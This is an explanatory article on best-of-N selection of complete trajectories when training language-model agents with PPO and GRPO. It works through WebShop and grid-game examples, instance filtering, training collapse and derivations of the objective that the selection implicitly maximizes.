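# Best-of-N selection of complete trajectories as a training signal for language-model agents

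## How a language-model agent is trained on its own attempts

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in several steps on something outside itself, such as a website or a game, and reads the response after each step. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Trajectory-level best-of-N selection is a rule for choosing which attempts the optimizer uses. The trainer samples N complete attempts, keeps the highest-scoring ones and discards the rest. The rule's effect on the model depends heavily on the rest of the training procedure.

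### One shopping task, one training step

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than $90. The agent can type a search query or click a button on the current page. A direct solution takes four actions, in which the agent searches for the shoe, opens the item's page, chooses the colour and clicks "Buy".

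The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over its next action given what has happened so far. A turn is one action plus the store's response. A trajectory (or rollout, or attempt) is one complete run at the task, with every action and response. A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to some turn, for example the search and the opened item page. The return is the total reward of the trajectory.

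WebShop gives a reward only when the agent makes a purchase. Yao and colleagues calculate it as the fraction of requested attributes, options and price limits that the product meets, multiplied by a factor for whether it is the right type of product. The sneaker request has two attributes, one option and one price limit, so an agent that buys the right shoe without choosing a colour gets 3/4. A purchase counts as a success only if it scores 1. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), the fullest direct test of best-of-N selection for agents, trains on purchase success alone. The example below does the same, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

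To begin a training step, the trainer holds the weights fixed, draws some tasks, and has the policy attempt each one several times. The attempts at one task form a group, and they usually differ because the policy is a probability distribution. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the training system on which Djuhera and colleagues build, draws 8 tasks and makes 16 attempts at each, so one step uses 128 trajectories. The environment scores the trajectories, the optimizer updates the weights, and the new policy produces the next batch. A run repeats this 100 to 200 times. When Wang and colleagues reused one batch for 5 or 10 updates, the agents learned more slowly and generalized worse than agents trained on a new batch for every update.

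### The policy gradient and the advantage

The update follows the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ so that the expected return $J(\theta)$ rises:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{K}\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_t$ it took at turn $t$, given the prefix $h_t$. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in weights that would make this action more likely after that prefix. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the action or the attempt did than expected. The update makes the action more likely if $\hat A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude produces a larger update. The sum runs over the $K$ turns of the attempt. The $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the trajectories that the current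 policy might produce, which the trainer estimates from the batch.

The formula contains no term for the store. Lambert (2026) derives the reason in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses, and only the policy's probabilities depend on the weights. The trainer therefore has to be able to run the store but doesn't need a mathematical description of it.

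Weighting each action by the return would give the correct gradient on average, but a very noisy one. With returns of 0 and 1, failures would contribute nothing and every success would make its actions more likely, however easy the task. The advantage removes much of this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because the action probabilities sum to one and the effect of adding the same weight to every action cancels out on average.

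### PPO and GRPO

The two standard algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a value function alongside the policy. The value function, usually a second copy of the language model, predicts the return still to come from any point in a trajectory. Wang and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both use settings that make the advantage equal to the reward that actually followed minus this prediction. If the value function predicts 0.6 once the agent has opened the right item, and the agent then buys it and receives a reward of 1, the advantage at that point is 0.4.

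PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where clipping means cutting $\rho$ off at the two limits. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an action that had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective goes flat once the probability passes 0.12, and there is no further gain from raising it. If the advantage is negative, the objective goes flat below 0.08. The clip stops only movement in the direction that the advantage already favours, as Lambert works through case by case; an action that has drifted the wrong way still gets a full correction. In practice trainers apply all this token by token, since each action is a string of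 text.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value function, which saves the memory for a second large model. Its baseline is the average return of the group, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the sneaker task and one succeeds. The mean return is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

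| Attempt | What the agent did | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched, opened the item, chose the colour, bought | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Bought the right shoe without choosing the colour | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Found the shoe and chose the colour, never clicked "Buy" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Clicked back and forth between filters until its turns ran out | 0 | −0.58 |

Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training makes all three correct actions in attempt 3 less likely, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If two of the four attempts succeeded, the advantage would be +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

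Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts ended the same way. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Lambert points out that omitting it has a drawback, since a rare success on a hard task may be the most useful attempt for the model to learn from.

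### When every attempt ends the same way

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, each return equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations either set the advantage to zero by convention or add a tiny constant to the denominator. Either way, the group contributes nothing. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the gradient of the clipped objective is also zero for any setting of the weights. Only a regularizer can still affect the policy, such as a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model.

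Groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail are common at the start of training. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Djuhera and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model solved 3% of WebShop tasks before training. At that rate, if every task were equally hard, about 61% of groups of 16 would consist entirely of failures. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the share higher.

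Later in training, all-success groups become more common, so fewer tasks contribute to each update. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for single-answer reasoning problems, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, so the amount of sampling varies from step to step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a method that measures each attempt's score against a fixed constant, so that a unanimous group still produces an update. PPO is less affected because its baseline is a prediction, and a unanimous group can still change the policy if the value function predicted the outcome incorrectly.

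### Training collapse and instance filtering

Most of the evidence on selecting attempts comes from WebShop and two small grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. It earns 1 for each box on a target, loses 1 for each box off target and 0.1 for each action, and earns 10 for finishing. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes. It moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

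On the symbolic games, Wang and colleagues found that plain PPO and GRPO often improved for a while and then collapsed. In a simple game with two options, the model's early attempts reasoned in varied ways, while late ones repeated fixed phrases. They named this the "Echo Trap" and attribute it to training that amplifies whatever phrasing happened to earn a reward, after which the model generates its next training data from that narrower range of phrasing. The spread of returns within groups gave an early warning. With PPO on FrozenLake, it dropped sharply around step 40, while the average reward did not fall until about step 90. By then the gradients were spiking, and recovery was unlikely once that happened.

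With instance filtering, the trainer computes the standard deviation of the returns in each task's group of trajectories, ranks the tasks by it, and updates only on the top fraction. Tasks that the policy always solves or always fails drop out. The filter selects whole tasks rather than individual attempts, so each remaining task keeps all its trajectories, including the failures.

With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the data extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% avoided the collapse. GRPO gained only modestly. Wang and colleagues chose keeping 25% as their default but warned that this may be too aggressive for other tasks. At that setting, the optimizer uses 2 of the 8 tasks, or 32 of the 128 attempts. The update takes less compute, but the trainer still has to generate all 128 attempts.

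In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) suggest why filtering might help beyond saving time. They separately measured the parts of the gradient that come from the task reward and from the regularizers. The task-reward part grew with the spread of returns, while the regularizer part stayed flat. On a low-spread task the regularizers therefore dominate, and they push the model in much the same way whatever the task is. The model's reasoning can then stay varied in its wording while depending less and less on the problem. To test the causal claim, they trained four separate runs, each on one quarter of the tasks ranked by spread. Performance fell steadily from the highest-spread quarter to the lowest.

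Their version of the filter keeps the highest-spread tasks, just enough of them to account for a set share of the total variance. The benefit looks real but uneven. With PPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, the filter raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. With GRPO, success rose 9 points on Sokoban but fell 3 points on FrozenLake. The average over four tasks rose for every algorithm they tried, though by less than a point for Dr. GRPO.

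The benefit of filtering also depends on what causes the spread in outcomes. When Wang, Gui and colleagues varied the randomness of FrozenLake's ice, filtering had a clear advantage up to 50% randomness and none at 80% to 100%. At those higher levels, two attempts with identical decisions can end differently, so a wide spread may reflect luck more than anything the policy could learn.

### Three problems with plain sampling

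Instance filtering does not change the attempts. The policy still runs each one from start to finish, independently of the others. Djuhera and colleagues name three problems with data gathered this way.

One difficulty is delayed reward. An agent that finds the sneakers, opens the page and picks the right colour, but never clicks "Buy", gets the same zero reward as an agent that did nothing useful. Returns then vary a lot between nearly identical attempts, and a value function gets little training signal from the middle of the task.

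Some mistakes are also irreversible. In their Sokoban example, the agent's obvious first move is to push the box right, which looks like progress. But the box ends up against a wall, and the square from which the agent would have to push it down is blocked. The puzzle can no longer be solved, yet the attempt continues until the agent runs out of turns.

These two problems affect the three environments differently. Sokoban gives some reward at every turn, but an early mistake cannot be undone. In WebShop, the agent can return to the search page at any point before buying, though this uses a few of its ten turns, and it gets no feedback on its progress until the end. FrozenLake has both problems, since a hole ends the attempt and the only reward is at the goal, and its slippery ice adds randomness.

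The last problem is lack of variety. A policy that has found one route to success may repeat it in every attempt at a task. Every attempt in the group then earns the same reward, so the advantages are zero and GRPO provides no further training signal from that task, even if a shorter or more reliable route exists. Djuhera and colleagues add that a policy trained on such data tends to overfit to particular actions and shortcuts.

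## Keeping the best L of N finished attempts

Trajectory-level best-of-N selection addresses these problems by sampling more attempts. The policy acts as it would under plain sampling, because selection starts only after every attempt has ended.

### The rule

For each task in a training step, the procedure has five steps:

1. The current policy makes N complete attempts from the same starting state, each independent of the others.
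2. The environment scores each attempt by its return.
3. The trainer ranks the N attempts and keeps the L with the highest returns.
4. The trainer computes advantages. Under GRPO, the mean and standard deviation come from the L kept attempts alone.
5. The optimizer updates the weights on the kept attempts.

Djuhera and colleagues set N to 32 and L to 16. They draw 16 tasks per step, so the policy makes 512 attempts and the selection keeps 256. They then apply instance filtering at the 25% setting, which keeps 4 of the 16 tasks. This leaves 64 attempts for the optimizer, one-eighth of the original 512.

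Training on all 32 attempts would use more of the data, but updates are harder to scale than generation. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) timed both on a 3-billion-parameter model answering school maths problems. Generating 512 answers per processor at once instead of 8 cut the time per token by a factor of 21. The update ran out of memory beyond 32 answers per processor. An agent also has to wait for its environment, so its generation may not speed up as much. Xu and colleagues call the top-L rule "max-reward down-sampling" and treat it as one of several ways to choose a subset.

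When returns are either 0 or 1, many attempts tie. If 8 of the 32 attempts succeed, the top 16 consist of those 8 and any 8 of the 24 failures. All failures have the same return, so an attempt that found the right sneakers and chose the colour can be discarded while one that never searched is kept.

### The corner example

Djuhera and colleagues illustrate the rule with the jammed-box Sokoban puzzle described above. A pillar blocks the direct path, so the agent has to push the box down and then right. Their drawing shows N = 4 attempts, some of which push right and get stuck. Another walks round to the square above the box, pushes it down and solves the puzzle. That attempt has the highest return, so the trainer keeps it and trains the policy on it.

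The drawing makes the rule look better than it is, partly because it describes the four attempts as trying four different directions, which independent sampling doesn't guarantee. Suppose the policy opens with the fatal push 90% of the time. Then all four attempts make the same mistake with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. With 32 attempts the figure falls to about 3%, so a larger N helps, but the policy still has to find the better opening by chance.

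The drawing also shows a single winner, which would be L = 1. GRPO can't learn from a group of one, because the attempt's return equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero. Setting L to 16 avoids this, but it also lets jammed attempts back into the training data whenever fewer than 16 of the 32 solve the puzzle. GRPO then gives those attempts negative advantages, which trains the model to avoid them.

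### Three uses of best-of-N

The name "best-of-N" covers three procedures that sample and score in the same way but use the winners differently.

One use of best-of-N selection is at inference, where the system makes N attempts, returns the best one to the user and leaves the model unchanged. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Every request takes the compute of N attempts, and the system needs some way to score them. An agent that acts in the real world also needs a copy of its environment to make the attempts in, because otherwise 32 attempts to buy one pair of sneakers could place 32 orders.

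Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the selected attempts. The trainer raises the probability of every token in them, as if a human expert had written them. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt. The trainer can take the best samples for each prompt or the best across the whole batch. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts and four answers to each, taking the five best answers overall selects two from one prompt and none from another. Djuhera and colleagues select within each task, so every task keeps 16 attempts at this stage.

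When a trainer for language-model agents passes the best L attempts to PPO or GRPO, the optimizer doesn't treat them all as good examples. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if it makes some of the kept attempts more likely, it makes others less likely. Clipping doesn't correct for the selection, because the probability ratio it uses doesn't account for the trainer discarding half the attempts.

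Suppose 8 of 32 attempts at the sneaker task succeed. At inference, the system would return one of the 8. An imitating trainer would copy all 8 and ignore the 24 failures. Under the top-16 rule, GRPO would reinforce the 8 successes and make 8 of the failures less likely. If 20 of the 32 succeed, the imitating trainer has 20 good examples, but GRPO gets 16 identical returns, so it learns nothing from them.

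The example also shows why imitation usually needs a threshold rather than a fixed quota. If only 8 attempts succeeded, imitating the top 16 would train the model on 8 failures.

### Where the rule comes from

Djuhera and colleagues trace their approach to Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. A slow tree search finds better plans than the neural network could produce alone, and the network learns to reproduce them quickly. The improved network then guides the next search. AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi through self-play, improved in much the same way.

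STaR (2022) applied a related loop to language models, training them on chains of reasoning they had written themselves. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), STaR generated one response per problem by always choosing the most likely token. On difficult problems, it put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write the reasoning. Each round of training restarted from the original pretrained model.

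RAFT (2023) is closer to the rule used for agents. It samples several responses to each prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, fine-tunes the current model on them and repeats. The basic procedure was common by then. Lambert lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the systems that used it.

Two later methods bring this kind of selection closer to reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues built RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT but still trains only on the highest-reward responses. In effect, it is a clipped policy update that gives every response it trains on an advantage of 1. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) introduces GFPO, which adds a selection step to GRPO. GFPO samples up to 24 responses per question, keeps at most 8, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over those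 it keeps. It gives the rest an advantage of zero.

Djuhera and colleagues use nearly the same procedure as GFPO, but they select on the return itself. GFPO selects on length or on reward per token because it was designed to make reasoning shorter. GRPO needs differences in return within a group, and a set of short responses can still contain both right and wrong answers. Selecting on the return removes some of the differences.

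### What GRPO receives when returns are 0 or 1

How much this matters depends on how often the policy already succeeds. Let $p$ be its success rate on a task. With 32 attempts, the expected number of successes is $32p$, and the trainer keeps up to 16 of them. The table uses expected counts to compare this with a plain group of 16. Each pair of advantages lists the value for a success first and a failure second.

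| Success rate | Plain 16: successes, failures | Advantages | Best 16 of 32: successes, failures | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 1, 15 | +3.87, −0.26 | 2, 14 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 12.5% | 2, 14 | +2.65, −0.38 | 4, 12 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 25% | 4, 12 | +1.73, −0.58 | 8, 8 | +1, −1 |
| 37.5% | 6, 10 | +1.29, −0.77 | 12, 4 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 50% | 8, 8 | +1, −1 | 16, 0 | none |
| 75% | 12, 4 | +0.58, −1.73 | 16, 0 | none |

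In a group of 4 successes and 12 failures, selection drops 8 of the failures and leaves an even split. Each success then gets a smaller advantage than before, but successes make up half of the group instead of a quarter. Each remaining failure counts for more.

By one measure, an even split of successes and failures is the most informative group GRPO can have. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with two-valued rewards and no KL penalty, the size of GRPO's gradient has an upper bound proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This bound is highest when half the attempts succeed. The sum of the advantages' absolute values follows the same pattern, at 16 for the even split and 13.9 for the plain group with 4 successes. By this measure, selection at a 25% success rate raises the available signal by about 15%, a modest gain for twice as many attempts.

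The same reasoning shows where selection stops helping. Below a success rate of one half, keeping the best half of the attempts doubles the share of successes from $p$ to $2p$. The variance of the kept group exceeds that of a plain group when

$$2p(1-2p)>p(1-p),$$

which holds only for $p<1/3$. Between one third and one half, the kept group has too many successes and too little contrast. From one half upwards, the expected group is all successes and GRPO gets no signal from it. A task that the policy solves half the time would have given the strongest signal under plain sampling.

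Xu and colleagues prove that when returns are 0 or 1, the subset with the greatest variance takes half its attempts from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom, here the top 8 and the bottom 8. At a 25% success rate, this maximum-variance rule and the top-16 rule both keep 8 successes and 8 failures. At 60%, with about 19 successes and 13 failures to choose from, the maximum-variance rule still keeps 8 of each, while the top-16 rule keeps 16 successes and no failures.

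The number of successes varies around these averages, so the change around a 50% success rate is gradual. The kept group contains only successes when at least 16 of the 32 attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, the binomial probability of this is 0.2% at a success rate of 25%, 16% at 40%, 57% at 50% and 91% at 60%. Without selection, a group of 16 attempts at a 60% success rate contains only successes 0.03% of the time.

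Selection has the advantage on hard tasks. A kept group consists entirely of failures only if all 32 attempts fail. The WebShop model began training with a 3% success rate, at which this happens to about 38% of groups, compared with 61% of plain groups of 16. Sampling more attempts makes a rare success more likely, and selection keeps that success in the group. This is probably the rule's most useful effect early in training, when most groups would otherwise provide no training signal.

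A trainer could also use the extra attempts to cover more tasks. The 512 attempts Djuhera and colleagues make per step would cover 32 tasks with 16 attempts each. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of selection methods had not tested different trade-offs between the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task, or tuned the learning rate for each setting. Its own experiments show that either choice can change which method looks better.

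### Instance filtering after selection

For instance filtering, Djuhera and colleagues measure the spread of returns over the 16 kept attempts, after the selection has already changed it.

Selecting the best attempts changes which tasks reach the optimizer. Under plain sampling, a task that the policy solves half the time has an expected standard deviation of 0.50, the highest possible, and would rank first. After selection, its expected standard deviation is zero and it ranks last. The expected standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 0.50 for a task with a 25% success rate, and from 0.33 to 0.43 for one with a 12.5% success rate. Selection and instance filtering together therefore favour harder tasks than instance filtering alone would.

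Filtering also limits the damage from all-success groups. It keeps only 4 of the 16 tasks, so the trainer can discard up to 12 groups whose attempts all earned the same reward without losing anything GRPO could have used. But if fewer than 4 tasks have any variation in reward, which becomes more likely as the policy improves, the filter has to make up the difference with groups whose advantages are all zero.

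Those groups can still change the weights slightly. Djuhera and colleagues remove the KL penalty but keep a small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied outputs. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues argue that such updates lead to reasoning that ignores the particular problem.

Reversing the order would not solve this for GRPO. If the trainer measured spread over all 32 attempts and then selected, the filter would favour tasks solved about half the time, and selection would remove most of their failures. Djuhera and colleagues interpret the spread measured after selection as the uncertainty that remains once selection has improved the data. They acknowledge that they did not separately test the interaction between selection and filtering, so their experiments can't show how much of the rule's effect comes from better attempts and how much from different tasks.

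### Why PPO behaves differently

PPO can still update the policy when all 16 kept attempts succeed, because its baseline is a prediction. If the value function predicts 0.5 at the start of a task and all 16 attempts return 1, the opening action of each attempt gets an advantage of +0.5. Training on the group then works much like imitation, with more weight on successes for which the value function predicted a low return.

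How long this lasts depends on which attempts train the value function. Suppose the true success rate is 50%. A value function trained on all 32 attempts would learn to predict about 0.5 at the start of an attempt, and the successes would keep their positive advantages. If it were trained only on the kept attempts, which are almost all successes, its prediction would climb towards 1 and the advantages would shrink towards zero. GRPO's problem would then return, but more slowly. The algorithm from Djuhera and colleagues passes only the selected groups to PPO, and they do not specify any other data for the value function.

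They use PPO for Sokoban and GRPO for FrozenLake and WebShop. This follows Wang and colleagues, who found PPO steadier on Sokoban and GRPO steadier on FrozenLake, probably because the slippery ice makes the value of a position hard to predict. They therefore use GRPO in the two environments where the task reward is 0 or 1, and all-success groups are a problem mainly in those two.

Sokoban has a further protection because its returns are graded. Each action subtracts 0.1 from the return, so a longer solution gets a lower return than a shorter one. When more than 16 attempts succeed, the selection can still rank them and will favour the shorter solutions.

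Graded returns would also give GRPO a signal, but not always a sensible one. If half of the 16 kept attempts solve the puzzle in one action fewer than the others, their returns may differ by only 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for an even split between success and failure. Something similar could happen in FrozenLake and WebShop, where Djuhera and colleagues subtract 0.1 when the model's output has the wrong format. If that penalty counts towards the return, one badly formatted success among 15 correctly formatted ones gets an advantage of −3.87, and GRPO reduces its probability as strongly as it would for a lone failure.

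## What objective the selected attempts make the policy pursue

Sampling more attempts without selection makes the policy gradient estimate less noisy but doesn't change its average. Selection also changes the average, so a trainer that keeps the best 16 of 32 attempts maximizes something other than the expected return. When returns are 0 or 1, a short calculation gives the actual objective.

### From the success rate to its logarithm

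Let $p$ be the probability that the policy succeeds at a task. Let $S$ be the score of an attempt, the sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ over its turns. Moving the weights along $S$ makes that whole attempt more likely.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies each attempt's score by its return $R$. With returns of 0 and 1, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,S]=\nabla p,$$

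so REINFORCE maximizes the success rate itself. Now suppose the trainer imitates successes and ignores failures. The average update becomes the average score among successes:

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid R=1]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,S]}{p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\nabla\log p.$$

For a single task this changes only the size of the step, since $\log p$ rises whenever $p$ does. The difference matters when many tasks share one set of weights. Suppose the policy fulfils one shopping request half the time and another 1% of the time. REINFORCE gives the two gradients equal weight, while imitation multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 100. Going from 1% to 2% on the hard request raises $\log p$ as much as going from 50% to 100% on the easy one.

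Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the average update of several algorithms as $w(p)\nabla p$, where the weight $w(p)$ is the derivative of the objective that the algorithm in effect maximizes. They find that rejection sampling maximizes something close to $\log p$, and GRPO something close to $\arcsin\sqrt p$. The arcsine comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For returns of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The match is approximate because real groups are finite and implementations add a small constant to the denominator. As that constant grows, the objective moves towards $p$.

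*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same arcsine objective for GRPO. It restricts the result to fully online training, where the policy being updated also generated the data.

### One success out of N

Optimizing $\log p$ exactly requires a success from every task. Davis and Recht show that a trainer can do this by sampling until it has a set number of successes, but a task with a 1% success rate then takes 100 attempts per success on average. With a fixed N, some groups contain no success.

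Suppose the trainer makes N attempts, imitates one success if there is one, and otherwise skips the task. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. The success it keeps is a fair draw from the policy's successes, so the average update is

$$\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]\,\nabla\log p=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

With N = 32, the weight on $\nabla p$ is about 2 at a success rate of 50%, which is the full weight that $\log p$ would give. At a success rate of 1%, the weight is about 27.5, only about a quarter of the $\log p$ weight at that rate, because 72% of the groups contain no success. With N = 1, the weight is 1 at every success rate, as in REINFORCE. Raising N therefore moves the objective gradually from $p$ towards $\log p$.

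*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over all the successes in a group gives the same weight. Its method, MaxRL, is built on this average. The paper also writes the weight in terms of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

REINFORCE uses only the first term of this sum. The later terms matter most when successes are rare.

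*SERA* (2026) examines how a fixed N shrinks the update, relative to the true gradient of $\log p$, much more for hard tasks than for easy ones. Different tasks pull the weights in different directions, so this uneven shrinkage can change the direction of the batch's update as well as its length. *SERA* addresses this by giving tasks with low success rates a larger share of the same total budget.

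### The best half passed to GRPO

Djuhera and colleagues use GRPO on the kept attempts in two of their three environments, but neither they nor Davis and Recht derive the resulting objective. It can be derived with the same approach, and the calculation here is original. It assumes that returns are 0 or 1 and that the trainer breaks ties without regard to what the attempts contain. It also assumes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and equal weight for every kept attempt, whatever its length. Finally, it assumes that there is no instance filtering or entropy bonus and that groups are large enough for the share of successes to equal its expected value.

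Let $q=pN/L$ be the share of successes among the kept attempts, as long as this is below 1. GRPO gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. After multiplying by the shares $q$ and $1-q$, both terms have size $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the average update is

$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid R=1]-\mathbb{E}[S\mid R=0]\Big).$$

The average score is $\nabla p/p$ among successes. Among failures it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, by the same argument applied to the probability of failing. The difference is $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which gives the weight

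$$w(p)=\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{p(1-p)}.$$

Setting N = L makes $q=p$ and recovers plain GRPO. If the trainer keeps half the attempts, $q=2p$. When the success rate is below one third, the kept group then has more variance than a plain group, and the weight is higher than plain GRPO's. Above one third the weight is lower than plain GRPO's, and from one half upwards it is zero because the kept group contains no failures.

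The table gives the weight on $\nabla p$ under each rule. Changing the learning rate scales a whole column, so the comparison that matters is between rows.

| Success rate | REINFORCE | log p | One success from 32 | Plain GRPO | GRPO on the best half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 27.5 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 33.3% | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
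| 40% | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0 |

Keeping the best half of the attempts and passing them to GRPO raises GRPO's weight on hard tasks by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$, well short of the weight imitation gives, and reduces it to zero on easy tasks. The procedure therefore does not maximize $\log p$.

The last two columns describe very large groups. For the group sizes that Djuhera and colleagues use, the weights can be calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, under the remaining assumptions. At a success rate of 1%, keeping 16 of 32 attempts gives a weight of 7.1, compared with 3.7 for a plain group of 16. Both weights are lower than in the table because most groups contain no success. Selection still nearly doubles the weight, because a group of 32 is almost twice as likely as a group of 16 to include a success. At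 a success rate of 50%, the weight is 0.6 with selection and 1.9 for the plain group. At 60%, it is 0.1 with selection and about 2 for the plain group.

The large-group objective is flat above a 50% success rate, so raising a task's success rate from 60% to 90% does not improve it. In practice, training probably doesn't stall at 50%, because finite groups leave some weight on tasks above that rate and what the policy learns from harder tasks can carry over to easier ones.

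Removing weight from easy tasks may help preserve variety in the policy's outputs. Plain GRPO's weight rises again as the success rate approaches 1, as the 90% row shows, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this may contribute to the loss of variety seen in GRPO-trained models. But the top-half rule also drops tasks that the policy fails half the time, which seems a large loss for that benefit.

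### Whether hard tasks deserve the extra weight

The best evidence for $\log p$ comes from experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. One experiment trained a model of about 3 million parameters on a million mazes. A REINFORCE-style method did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL did with 4, and GRPO did worse with 128 than MaxRL did with 16.

On a fixed set of school maths problems, GRPO and the REINFORCE-style method reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them at around 30 passes and kept improving. With models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on harder maths, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks.

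These results support the $\log p$ weighting, but they don't directly support the top-L rule with GRPO, whose weights look quite different. They also come from tasks with a single answer, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* leaves multi-turn training to future work.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these transforms to the plain success rate. If the model is flexible enough to solve every task, all the objectives have the same maximum, where every success rate is 1. They compare the choice to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better option varies by task. Their argument is fair for training that runs to perfection, but it applies less to a run of 100 or 200 steps, in which the weighting decides what the model learns first.

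*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$ in such short runs, where $\gamma=0$ gives REINFORCE and $\gamma=1$ gives $\log p$. It argues that $\gamma=1$ is a useful reference point but not always the best choice. Giving hard tasks more weight helps only if the model can improve on them and that improvement raises the score on the final test.

MaxRL also adds noise. If one attempt out of 32 succeeds, REINFORCE moves the weights by 1/32 of that attempt's score. MaxRL moves them by the whole score, so a single success counts for as much as the average of 32 successes would, even if the agent found the right product by luck.

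### Returns with more than two values

Graded returns make the objective harder to describe, because a single success rate no longer sums up the policy. It is still possible to say which attempts get through. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that one attempt returns $r$ or less. All N attempts return $r$ or less with probability $F(r)^N$. If ties never occur, differentiating this gives the distribution of the single best attempt:

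$$\pi^{(N)}(\tau)=N\,F\big(R(\tau)\big)^{N-1}\,\pi(\tau).$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same density for best-of-N sampling. With N = 32, selection makes attempts at the very top of the range 32 times as common as they are under the policy, and makes attempts below about the 89th percentile rarer.

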